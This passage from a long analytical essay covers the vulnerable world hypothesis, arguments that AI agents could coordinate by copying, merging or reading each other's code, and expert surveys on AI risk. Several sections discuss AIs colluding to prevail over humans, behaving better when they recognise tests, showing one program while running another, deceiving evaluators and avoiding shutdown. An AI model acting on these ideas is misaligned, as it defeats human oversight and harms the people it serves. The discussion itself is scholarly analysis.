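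Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible acts, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

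Variety among states' policies gives no protection when everyone's risk depends on the weakest policy. If a biological technology were so powerful that one malicious use could kill billions, and every state but one controlled it, people everywhere would still be in danger. Bostrom says it would be unacceptable for even one state to refuse the necessary controls, including a well-run democracy that refused because it valued privacy.

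Bostrom's general remedy is much stronger global governance combined with policing that can stop almost any individual. To show how far this might go, he describes a world in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around the neck and AI analyzes the recordings. Such a system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output.

This is close to what Caplan fears, and Bostrom acknowledges the problem. A world government would be a "single point of failure", since it could be captured by a harmful ideology and forbid the experiments that might reveal a better way. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh that danger. He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

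Coordinated governments could also cause a catastrophe. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release 6 megatons of energy, and at most 8. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Scientists had earlier calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and Bostrom points out that it was lucky the error was not in that calculation instead. An independent check before anyone went ahead might have prevented such a catastrophe, but different national policies would not have, since one explosion would have been enough to ignite the atmosphere.

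Critics doubt the world is this fragile. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that it is becoming more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. But a few may be enough if the means are easy to use. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, notes that a single well-intentioned actor who misjudged an AI system might also cause a catastrophe.

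The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor object to the remedy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they warn that drastic measures against superintelligent AI could make things much worse if the premises behind them are wrong. A later essay from the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, calls attempts to keep dangerous AI in few hands "brittle", because they depend on a single chokepoint. It favours resilience, which means spreading defences across society. Defences against a pandemic might include early detection and rapid vaccine production. Such defences could turn a catastrophe into a disaster from which people can recover, but Bostrom doubts that they will always be possible, because some weapons may be far easier to build than to defend against.

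### Which AI rules can differ

The two sides are mostly thinking about different kinds of mistake. Variety in rules is useful when a mistake mainly hurts the country that makes it, and that country can correct it, but a common rule is more valuable when the harm crosses borders and nobody can undo it.

A rule about using AI to screen job applicants belongs on the first side. One country might require a human to review every rejection, while another requires companies to test their software for bias. If either rule works badly, most of the people it harms will live in the country that adopted it. That country's government can change the rule after seeing how the other country's rule worked, although some applicants will already have lost a job unfairly. Kerry and colleagues expect much of the response to bias and discrimination to come from national governments.

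Disagreement between governments offers less protection when the rule concerns publishing the weights of a model that could help an amateur make a pandemic virus. A government that wrongly allowed publication could not recall the copies, and the virus would spread to other countries. Governments could agree by treaty on a minimum standard and let any country be stricter. That would preserve some variety, but it would not protect them if the minimum were too strict and held back vaccine research everywhere. Regular reviews and a practical way to amend the treaty would make such a mistake easier to correct.

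Many rules fall between these two. A fake video can cross borders in seconds, but people can often expose it later. A national surveillance system may affect only one country and still be impossible for its citizens to remove. Rules on training AI models might seem local, but a company can avoid them by moving its data centre somewhere more permissive. Ostrom found the same problem with emissions.

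Governments will also disagree about where a rule belongs, because those that expect AI to change the world quickly will think fewer mistakes can be undone.

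## The view that artificial agents would be more united than people

Human governments may never agree on which mistakes they could undo, but some writers expect artificial agents to have much less trouble agreeing. They make three claims: one AI would be more consistent than one person, several AIs would agree more than several people do, and AIs could keep bargains that people cannot. Any of these could be true without the others. Most of the arguments date from 2008 to 2019, before AI agents did much practical work. They describe what advanced systems would be like, and only experiments can show whether today's systems fit that description.

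### Consistency as protection against exploitation

The best-known argument for consistency comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*. An agent with circular preferences can lose resources for nothing, as the traveller who kept swapping tickets did. According to an economics theorem he cites, an agent can rule out such losses only by acting as if it maximizes expected utility. An agent maximizes expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome of an action by its estimated probability, adding up the results, and choosing the action with the highest total.

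Competition and natural selection also push people towards rational behaviour, but they act only on weaknesses that somebody is already exploiting. Omohundro argues that an AI able to rewrite itself would look for every possible weakness in advance and remove it, unless the repair took too many resources. It would also protect its utility function from change, because a later version with different goals would work against its present ones.

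Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, finds a gap in this argument. The theorem applies to agents whose preferences meet four conditions. Philosophers have shown how to exploit agents that break any of the first three, but not agents that break the fourth, continuity. Someone who would refuse any risk of death, however tiny, for an extra pound breaks continuity. That person would pay a penny to remove a risk of death whether it was 10 percent or one in a billion. This may be odd, but it does not guarantee a loss, so the threat of exploitation does not show that an AI would satisfy continuity. Bales thinks more careful versions of the argument may do better.

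Another objection, raised in *AI prediction case study 5*, is that an agent that others could exploit in theory may not suffer much from it in practice. The traveller with circular preferences is safe if nobody offers the right tickets. For an agent to rewrite itself around a single utility function is also risky, because anything the function leaves out might be lost for good. An AI that did not understand itself well might prefer to stay a little inconsistent.

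Even perfect consistency would not make artificial agents agree. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. His examples include an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and another whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips.

### Copies that share a goal

The usual reason for expecting AIs to agree is that people could copy them. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, connects this to Olson's work on free riders. People evolved to look after themselves, so they hold back from group efforts that would succeed or fail whether or not they helped. Designers could build minds with no self-interest, and identical copies of such a mind might cooperate perfectly, with no need for policing. Bostrom later listed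 "goal coordination" among the advantages of digital minds in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, the idea is that duplicates of one mind could have well-aligned goals.

Copying an AI helps with cooperation only if each copy aims for a good result for the group. In the public goods game, ten copies that each aimed to get units for themselves would all keep their units, just as ten selfish people would. But if each copy aimed to make the group's total as high as possible, it would contribute.

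Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers a harder case, software that closely imitates particular human brains and so starts out with human motives. The owners could test one such mind in staged situations, save it once they were sure of its loyalty, and run as many copies of the saved version as they liked. Each copy would consent to be deleted after a short period of work, before its values had time to drift, and a fresh copy would replace it. Shulman calls such a group a superorganism and argues that its members could solve collective action problems without any law to make them cooperate.

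But such a group might be more dangerous to its neighbours. Shulman imagines a surprise attack that would destroy a rival power but provoke retaliation that killed 90 percent of the attackers. Individuals who valued their own lives would see that as a disaster, but a superorganism could restore its members from saved copies, so the losses might not deter it.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values improve coordination, but perhaps not by much. In both nature and human organizations, values are more alike on a small scale than on a large one, for example within a firm than within a nation. As the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may drift apart, and finding and correcting the differences can take a lot of resources. Replacing every copy with a fresh one would prevent drift, but it would limit how far copies could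 specialize. The best all-round copy might be much worse at each job than a copy that had adapted to it. Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade would bring most of the same gains more efficiently.

Hanson adds that even agents with identical values can coordinate badly. Suppose two copies of an AI both want to save two damaged dams. Each has time to repair one, and they cannot contact each other. If they reason the same way, they will both go to the same dam. If each tosses a coin instead, they will cover both dams only half the time. To reliably save both, they would need a way to communicate or a plan made in advance.

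The computer engineer Wei Dai, who has written on this subject since 2008, thinks Hanson's point matters less because most of the difficulty of coordinating in the real world comes from differences in values. One critic offered the counterexample of citizens who all hate a dictator but fail to rise up together. Dai answered that these citizens do not really share values, since each would rather somebody else took the risk. Two AIs that wanted the same future for the whole world would have no such reason to leave the risk to the other.

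That answer deals with free riding but not with the dams. It also assumes that each AI knows what the other wants. An AI unsure whether another shared its goal would have reason to keep its resources instead of handing them over.

Copies would also tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them might add little more than one independent judge in Condorcet's jury theorem. Rival governments are unlikely to give their AIs a common goal, so those AIs would have to bargain to act together.

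### Merging instead of fighting

Suppose two AIs both claim the same 10 units of a resource. A fight would destroy 4 units and leave the winner with the other 6. Each would win half the time, so each can expect 3 units from fighting. If they share the units equally, each gets 5.

However, each AI might do even better by breaking the agreement. Suppose an AI that attacked while the other kept the peace would win 90 percent of the time. The attacker could then expect 5.4 units and the victim 0.6. The table gives X's expected units first.

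| | Y keeps the peace | Y attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **X keeps the peace** | 5, 5 | 0.6, 5.4 |
| **X attacks** | 5.4, 0.6 | 3, 3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one between State A and State B, so a bare promise of peace is worthless.

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, suggested that two AIs could cooperate by building a third AI that maximized a weighted average of their utility functions, and then handing over everything they owned to it. Neither would have anything left to attack with, and the new AI would have no private aims. People do not have this option. Two companies that trade have to haggle and enforce contracts. If they merge, they avoid some of that trouble, but the new company still has managers and employees with aims of their own.

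X and Y would have to check only the new AI, and only while building it. Dai thinks this would be much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running, and concludes that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one. AIs that could not merge might instead rewrite themselves to share a common goal and have a trusted third party check that they had done so. This process could stop when only two groups were left, because no third party would remain to check them.

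A verified merger that gives each side 5 units is better for both than a fight, but so is any other split that gives each side more than 3. X could get anywhere from just over 3 units to just under 7. Verification makes an agreement safe, but it doesn't determine how the two sides divide the units.

Giving X's and Y's aims nearly equal weight in the average would not always divide the units nearly equally. If each additional unit is worth as much as the last to X, and the same is true for Y, a merged AI that gave X's aims 51 percent of the weight and Y's 49 percent would spend all 10 units on X's aims. Y would do better to fight. The two would have to write a particular split into the new AI's goal, or perhaps toss a coin to decide who got everything.

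The power to make unbreakable commitments could even make bargaining harder. If X is first to commit to fighting unless it gets 6.9 units, Y does better to accept 3.1 than to fight for an expected 3. But if each makes this commitment before learning of the other's, they will fight.

Differing beliefs could also prevent a merger. If X and Y were each certain of winning a fight, each would demand at least 6 units, but there are only 10 to share. AIs that could exchange all their evidence might be less likely to disagree in this way, though each would still gain by exaggerating its strength.

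### Programs that read each other

AIs might be able to make binding commitments without merging. Bostrom suggests that an agent could adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others verify that it had done so. The same method works for threats. Omohundro describes an agent that adds a desire for revenge to its utility function, even revenge that would hurt the agent, and then reveals this to deter attackers.

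Game theorists have a formal version of such commitments, called program equilibrium. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers players who each submit a computer program to play a game for them, where each program can read the other's text. X might submit a program that keeps the peace if Y's program is identical to it and attacks otherwise. Both sides get 5 units if Y submits the same program, but Y can expect at most 3 if it submits any other. Neither side gains by changing its program, so peace is stable even in a single round, with no court and no later chance to retaliate.

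An ordinary promise fails in this game because Y can break it without affecting what X does, but any change to Y's program also changes X's action.

Tennenholtz also proves more generally that programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could get if the others tried to minimize its payoff. For X and Y that minimum is 3 units. If the game also let them choose how to divide the resource, every split that gives each of them 3 to 7 units could therefore be an equilibrium, and the theory would not predict which one to expect.

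Tennenholtz's solution is also fragile, because two programs count as different if one of them contains an extra space. Two rival companies would be unlikely to write identical programs by accident. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call these equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run each other instead of comparing texts, so that each responds to how the other behaves. Two programs that each simulated the other could run forever, since X's program would have to simulate Y's simulation of X, and so on. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that usually runs the other program and copies what it does, but has a small chance of cooperating without running it. Eventually one of the nested simulations cooperates without running another, and the chain ends.

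A program can also search for mathematical proofs about the other program. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes two such programs. A trusting program cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect, while a wary program defects unless it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Both consider only proofs up to a certain length. Against an opponent that always defects, a trusting program limited to proofs of ten characters finds none, so it cooperates and loses. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

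If they search long enough, two wary programs cooperate with each other and two trusting ones defect, the opposite of what one might expect. The logician Martin Löb proved that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. If there were a short enough proof that two wary programs both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, such a proof therefore exists, and the programs find it and cooperate. By the same reasoning, two trusting programs find a proof that they both defect, so they defect.

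Critch and colleagues conclude that the outcome of a single game can surprise people even when the agents can see everything about one another. So a government that published its AI negotiator's program to reassure a rival could get the opposite of what it wanted.

### Whether AIs could check each other

The programs in these proofs are only a few lines long, and their authors chose every rule in them. Developers train modern AI models by adjusting billions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody writes down the model's goals. Hanson doubted that the values of a large mind would be easy to separate from the rest of it. Several people raised a similar objection when Dai returned to the idea of merging in 2019, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. If trained networks have no distinct utility functions, two of them cannot merge by averaging those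 functions.

Dai gave several answers. An AI would only need to find the part of its network that encodes its utility function, not express the function as a formula. If only some AIs had goals that were easy to separate, those AIs could merge and might then outcompete the rest. Even AIs with no utility function could negotiate and jointly build a successor with compromise values. This last answer is the most persuasive because it does not depend on how the original AIs work. But they would still need to know how to give a new AI the values they had agreed on, which human developers cannot yet do reliably.

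The AIs would also have to be able to interpret what they had built. One critic compared AIs inspecting each other's weights to people trying to build trust by looking at each other's brain scans. All the information may be there, but neither side knows how to identify a commitment in it. An AI could instead run a copy of its partner and observe how it behaves in various situations. That would work only if the copy did not recognize the test and behave better than usual.

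An AI could also show its partner one program and run another. Dai's original proposal avoids part of this problem because the AIs verify a new system instead of each other. They could build it at a site both monitor and transfer their resources to it gradually, so that neither would gain much by cheating at any one step. Even so, one of them might secretly keep some resources or a copy of itself. Police may also have more trouble finding a program than a person who breaks a contract, because the program can run on a computer in another country.

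Dai expects AIs to become better at detecting lies as they become better at telling them, and so sees no reason to think they will cheat each other more successfully than people do. That may be right, but nobody knows which skill will improve faster.

Dai also makes a broader argument that does not rely on any particular method. Designers can try out a far wider range of minds than evolution did, and some of those minds should be much better than people at coordination. Because coordination is a competitive advantage, designers will look for such minds. A critic replied that the greatest advantage often goes to those who benefit from other people's cooperation without giving anything in return. Dai answered that the argument concerns cooperation with some means of making sure it is mutual, but this means the argument still depends on verification.

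The claim about copies has the strongest support, since software is easy to copy and an owner has good reason to want its agents to work together. The claim about bargains is less certain, but it matters more for relations between governments, whose agents will probably have different goals.

### What it would mean for governance

If AIs could bind themselves to agreements and people could not, people might lose out. Hanson once suggested that humans could live safely among far more capable machines if the machines kept the peace with humans through the same law they used among themselves. In the 2019 post, Dai objects that AIs able to merge would not need law among themselves, so relying on that law to protect humans would be futile. A government that tried to play rival AIs off against each other might find that they had reached a deal without it. European empires were bitter rivals in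 the nineteenth century, but they divided most of Africa among themselves largely by agreement.

AIs might not need to be especially united to prevail over humans. Spanish conquistadors fought one another even as they conquered the Americas. Divisions among humans could be enough to let AIs that coordinate only moderately well succeed.

Governments could also use such agents to reach agreements. Shulman imagines two states that distrust each other and want to restrict a dangerous technology. Each contributes trusted copies to joint inspection teams, which work inside a program that both states can examine. Any inspector can raise the alarm on its own, but only in public messages too short to contain codes. The states regularly reset the inspectors to an earlier saved version, which erases any secrets they have seen. Such resets would remove one of the main obstacles to inspecting AI companies,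 the fear that an inspector will learn enough to help a competitor. But Shulman warns that a state could use the same loyal copies to create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

Agents that faithfully served rival owners would inherit their owners' conflicts. If State A and State B each sent an AI to negotiate using its own government's payoffs, the AIs would face the same prisoner's dilemma as their governments. Making the AIs more consistent would not help them cooperate, though a binding commitment would.

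Two governments that disagreed about the danger of AI could still coordinate if each used a program that held back only when the other's did. If State B thought a catastrophe very unlikely but still preferred shared restraint to a race, these programs would prevent it from gaining by racing while the other state held back. But if State B expected to win the race and preferred that to shared restraint, a program that faithfully represented it would race.

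The commitment would also have to bind both the government and its agent. If State A could switch off or retrain its negotiator after signing, State B would be relying on State A's government, as it would with a human ambassador. Dai sees a related problem for AI safety. An AI that lets people shut it down or change it might be unable to merge with one that does not. Governments that wanted their agents' promises to be fully credible might therefore have to give up the power to correct those agents.

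## What people who disagree about AI risk disagree about

The five views of the problem rest partly on different guesses about whether people disagree mainly over beliefs, values or interests. So far, researchers have tested these guesses mostly on experts.

### Where experts' arguments part ways

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. The podcast's interviews often last two or three hours. Two language models separately broke down each guest's remarks into conclusions and supporting premises, and a third model compared the two versions and produced a final one. This gave 1,943 conclusions, most resting on four to seven premises.

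A premise could state a fact, forecast an event, claim that one thing causes another, judge something good or bad, or define a term. Guests often left premises unsaid. For example, someone who wants to slow AI down because it could kill everyone is also assuming that human extinction would be bad. The arguments for 76 percent of the conclusions needed such unstated premises, and the models supplied them.

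Koçak and colleagues then paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different guest on the same topic, and had the models look for premises that contradicted each other. For example, of the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, LeCun thinks people can manage the risk of an AI catastrophe, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can keep a superintelligence under control permanently. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether the world could recover from a serious failure.

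The table gives the share of disagreements of each type in three debates. It leaves out disagreements about definitions, which were rare.

| Debate | Causes | Forecasts | Facts | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 40% | 26% | 19% | 11% |
| Jobs | 38% | 48% | 8% | 7% |
| Human relationships | 42% | 11% | 7% | about 33% |

Disagreements about causes, forecasts and facts are all belief disagreements. Together they make up about 85 percent of the total on existential risk and 93 percent on jobs, but only about 60 percent on relationships. In that debate, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not deny that chatbots can make people less lonely, as the chatbot entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda had argued. Huberman's objection was that human company is better. (The debate on relationships is small, so the larger role of values there could be due to chance.)

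The guests rarely disagreed about the present. Facts made up 39 percent of the premises in the debate on existential risk but only 19 percent of the disagreements. Optimists and pessimists mostly agree about what AI is like today but expect different things to follow from it.

These guests all appeared on one podcast that favours scientific and technical arguments, and a series on religion or labour politics might have produced more conflict over values. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the arguments the models had extracted and accepted 196 without reservation, but their check did not cover how the models later classified the disagreements.

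Conflicts of interest are a bigger gap. An executive whose company would lose money in a slowdown is unlikely to give that as a reason on a podcast, and would more likely predict that AI will be safe, which the models would count as a forecast. Koçak and colleagues study only the reasons people express, and make no claim about why people hold their opinions. Their results are evidence against the idea that values are the main source of disagreement among experts, but cannot show how many of the forecasts are sincere.

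### Eight weeks of debate

If experts disagree mainly about beliefs, long and careful discussion might bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a test of this. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group were all experts in the field. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Over eight weeks they read, made forecasts and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

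At the start of the debate, the median concerned participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25 percent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1 percent. By the end, the medians were 20 percent and 0.12 percent, and many participants did not attribute the changes in their estimates to the debate.

The sceptics and the concerned participants disagreed about what would happen after "powerful AI" arrived. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Yet the two groups gave powerful AI almost the same chance of arriving by 2100 (90 percent for the sceptics and 88 percent for the concerned). Misunderstanding does not explain their disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Nor does the lack of a shared definition of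 AI, which Nagar and Eaves blame for much of the trouble between governments, because the participants used a common definition of "powerful AI".

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether, by 2030, the testing organisation METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But even a top crux was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap.

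The same evidence can raise both groups' estimates of AI risk and still widen the gap between them. Suppose a finding of dangerous abilities would raise the concerned group's estimate from 20 to 30 percent and the sceptics' from 0.12 to 1 percent. The sceptics' estimate would be about eight times higher, but the gap would grow from about 20 percentage points to 29.

The forecasts reflected different habits of thought. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that the arrival of humans on most continents had led to the extinction of many large mammals.

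The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so the gap between them is weak evidence about experts in general. Participants in such projects on other subjects can be stubborn too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34 percent reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer.

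Past accuracy does not settle which side to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 about AI and other global dangers. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025.

### How forecasts have changed since

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run a larger project, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), that surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the American public every month. For one question, they rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the average answers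 of people who answered this question twice, about nine months apart.

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. Nine months of watching AI improve seems to have reduced disagreement between experts and superforecasters more than the eight weeks of debate did in 2023. However, this question was about AI's importance rather than its danger, and the participants had not been chosen for their disagreement.

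In another survey, conducted in May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and 10 percent if it progressed rapidly.

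Two experts could therefore agree on how dangerous each pace of progress would be and still disagree about the overall risk. If rapid and slow progress were the only possibilities, an expert who was 90 percent sure of rapid progress would put the overall risk at 9.2 percent, and one who was 90 percent sure of slow progress would put it at 2.8 percent. Experts will know by 2030 which pace was correct, but disagreement about pace makes only a threefold difference in this example, whereas the two groups' estimates in 2023 differed by a factor of more than 150.

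### What counts as a catastrophe, and who is asked

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates that sound far more alarming. It draws on a 2025 survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

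For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming organisations and governments carried on as they were, the average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe within five years was above 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest, 21.5 percent, was for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. Assuming they made practical, affordable efforts to reduce the risks, the average estimate was still above 10 percent for five risks.

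Saeri and colleagues point out that these risks probably overlap. A single AI-designed virus, for example, could count under several headings. It would therefore be wrong to combine the figures as if the risks were independent. Eighteen independent risks of 10 percent would give an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe, but Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the overall chance.

An average can also hide disagreement. It would be 10 percent whether every expert answered 10 percent or a fifth answered 50 percent and the rest zero. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe. They publish how much the experts agreed at the end on other questions, such as who is most vulnerable, but not how much views converged between rounds. It is therefore unclear whether seeing one another's reasons made much difference. Even the most common concern,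 weapons and cyberattacks, was among the top three for only 27 percent of the experts.

The word "catastrophe" also covers very different events.

| Harm from AI | Period | Who answered | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | Panel experts, 2026 | 62% |
| More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society | By 2030 | Saeri and colleagues' experts, 2025 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |
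| Deaths of more than a tenth of humanity | By 2030, with rapid progress | Panel experts, 2026 | 1% |
| Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | Concerned group, 2023 | 20% |
| Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | Sceptics, 2023 | 0.12% |

Definitions explain much of the spread, but the choice of experts probably matters too. The median panel expert thought that if an event in the top row happened at all, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. That implies a roughly 16 percent chance by then of any AI disaster with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Saeri and colleagues' experts put the chance of something usually much worse at 21.5 percent for a single kind of risk. Their definition included harms such as the collapse of democracy, which may explain part of the difference. But these experts specialized in AI risk and rated only their own areas, and some had volunteered. Saeri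 and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts. Of those who gave a region, 79 percent came from Europe or North America.

The make-up of a panel can decide its result. Suppose each member of a group of 11 puts the risk at either 20 percent (the concerned view) or 0.12 percent (the sceptical view). With six concerned members, the median is 20 percent. If a sceptic replaces one of them, the median falls to 0.12 percent, although nobody has changed their mind.

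Experts find it much easier to agree on what to study. In May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore to set priorities for AI safety research. They came from leading AI companies, government safety institutes, universities and civil society, and included researchers from the United States and China. They agreed, for example, on the need for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and for safeguards on models that anyone can download.

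That agreement came partly from the process itself. People who attend a meeting on AI safety already tend to think the subject deserves more research, and the organisers revised the list of priorities over several rounds to set out what participants broadly agreed on. They also left out policy, and a company can support better safety tests without promising to cancel a model that fails them.

In 2023, both the concerned participants and the sceptics were interested in tests for dangerous abilities, because each group thought the results might change its mind. That made agreement easy to reach, but it may also make the agreement useful, since people who put the danger at 20 percent and people who put it at 0.12 percent can want the same research.

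### The public

In the spring 2026 surveys, the American public was less worried than the experts about AI disasters but also less hopeful about AI's overall effect. The median member of the public put the chance of an AI disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 35 percent, compared with the experts' 62 percent. Only 42 percent of the public expected AI's overall effect on the country over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5 percent of the experts.

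The difference may lie in how people expect AI to affect everyday life. About 39 percent of the public thought that AI would make people worse at difficult decisions, and two-thirds thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. The experts were equally pessimistic about relationships. So even if a government convinced voters that AI would not cause a disaster, they might still not support AI.

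Opinion also differs between countries, though perhaps less than national averages suggest. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 percent of respondents in China but only 39 percent in the United States agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. Picking one respondent at random from each country would give a 57 percent chance that only one of them agreed. The chance would be 48 percent for two Americans and 28 percent for two Chinese respondents. So an American would be almost as likely to disagree with another American as with someone from China.

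These figures are a rough guide at best, because the question was about products rather than catastrophes, and Ipsos's online sample in China is more urban and educated than the country as a whole. But they suggest that if the American and Chinese governments cannot agree, the reason is not a clash between two united publics.

### Which disagreements evidence could reduce

Evidence is most likely to help resolve disagreements about forecasts for the next few years and about testable claims about causes, such as whether a safeguard stops a model from helping to make a weapon. It will help less with the long-range forecasts that divided the two groups in 2023, because nobody can check in time whether AI will replace humans as the main force in the world in 2045 or in 2450. However, the sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory would.

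Some disagreements would remain even if everyone made the same forecasts. Saeri and colleagues note that their experts' disagreements about who is vulnerable to AI are largely factual, while those about who is responsible for preventing harm are largely about values. If a criminal used an AI model to commit fraud, experts could agree on every step of what happened and still disagree about whether the company that rented out the computers should share the blame.

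People who agree that extinction would be terrible can also disagree about how much to give up to avoid a small chance of it. The same panel that associated rapid progress with a higher risk of catastrophe also expected great benefits from it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* mentions a ten-year jump in life expectancy. Two people who accepted both forecasts could still make opposite choices, much like the two governments that disagreed about whether to wait for new medicines.

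In the game between State A and State B, the score given to a catastrophe can decide whether the two states cooperate. At a score of −10, a state wants to hold back alongside its rival only if it thinks a race has more than about a 7 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A government that accepted the concerned group's estimate would want to hold back, while one that accepted the sceptics' estimate would race. If both governments scored a catastrophe at −1,000, the threshold would fall to about 0.1 percent, just below the sceptics' estimate. Even the sceptical government would then prefer to hold back if it was at least 83 percent sure that the other would too. The two governments could cooperate while still disagreeing about the risk, because they agreed on how bad a catastrophe would be.

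Koçak and colleagues warn that disputes about AI risk, which are now mostly about causes and forecasts, could turn into conflicts over identity and values. Evidence would then be less likely to settle them, so research that could change minds may be more useful now than later.

Even a scientific consensus might not change what governments do, because governments act for reasons that the expert studies hardly measure. An expert answering an anonymous survey only has to estimate how likely a disaster is, while a government also has to consider who would gain from preventing it. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study held AI developers and governments most responsible for addressing the risks, but considered users and the wider public most vulnerable. Those with the most power to prevent harm may therefore not be the ones who suffer most from it.

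The Chinese government and American AI executives now warn of some of the same dangers. In September 2026 the technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that official Chinese guidance lists AI systems that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. But Zhao expects Beijing to judge a plan like Amodei's by its effect on competition as well as on safety. Better evidence that AI systems can escape might persuade both governments that the danger is real, but it would not make China more willing to accept being permanently behind the United States.

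## Whether AI systems are more consistent than people

Governments weigh safety against competition, so their decisions about AI can look inconsistent. Some writers expect artificial agents to be more consistent, but their arguments mostly concern future systems. Researchers have since tested language models already in use, and the results depend on which kind of consistency they measure.

A model can be consistent in one way and inconsistent in another. Suppose an official asks a model whether to ban a risky kind of AI research or license it. The model is inconsistent across repeated runs if it recommends a ban, then recommends licences when asked exactly the same question again. It is inconsistent across wording if it recommends whichever option the official mentions first. It is inconsistent across situations if it chooses licences over a ban, but switches to the ban after the licence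 system is improved.

### Choices between unrelated outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two events they preferred. The pairs came from 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options, then calculated the percentage of times a model chose each event.

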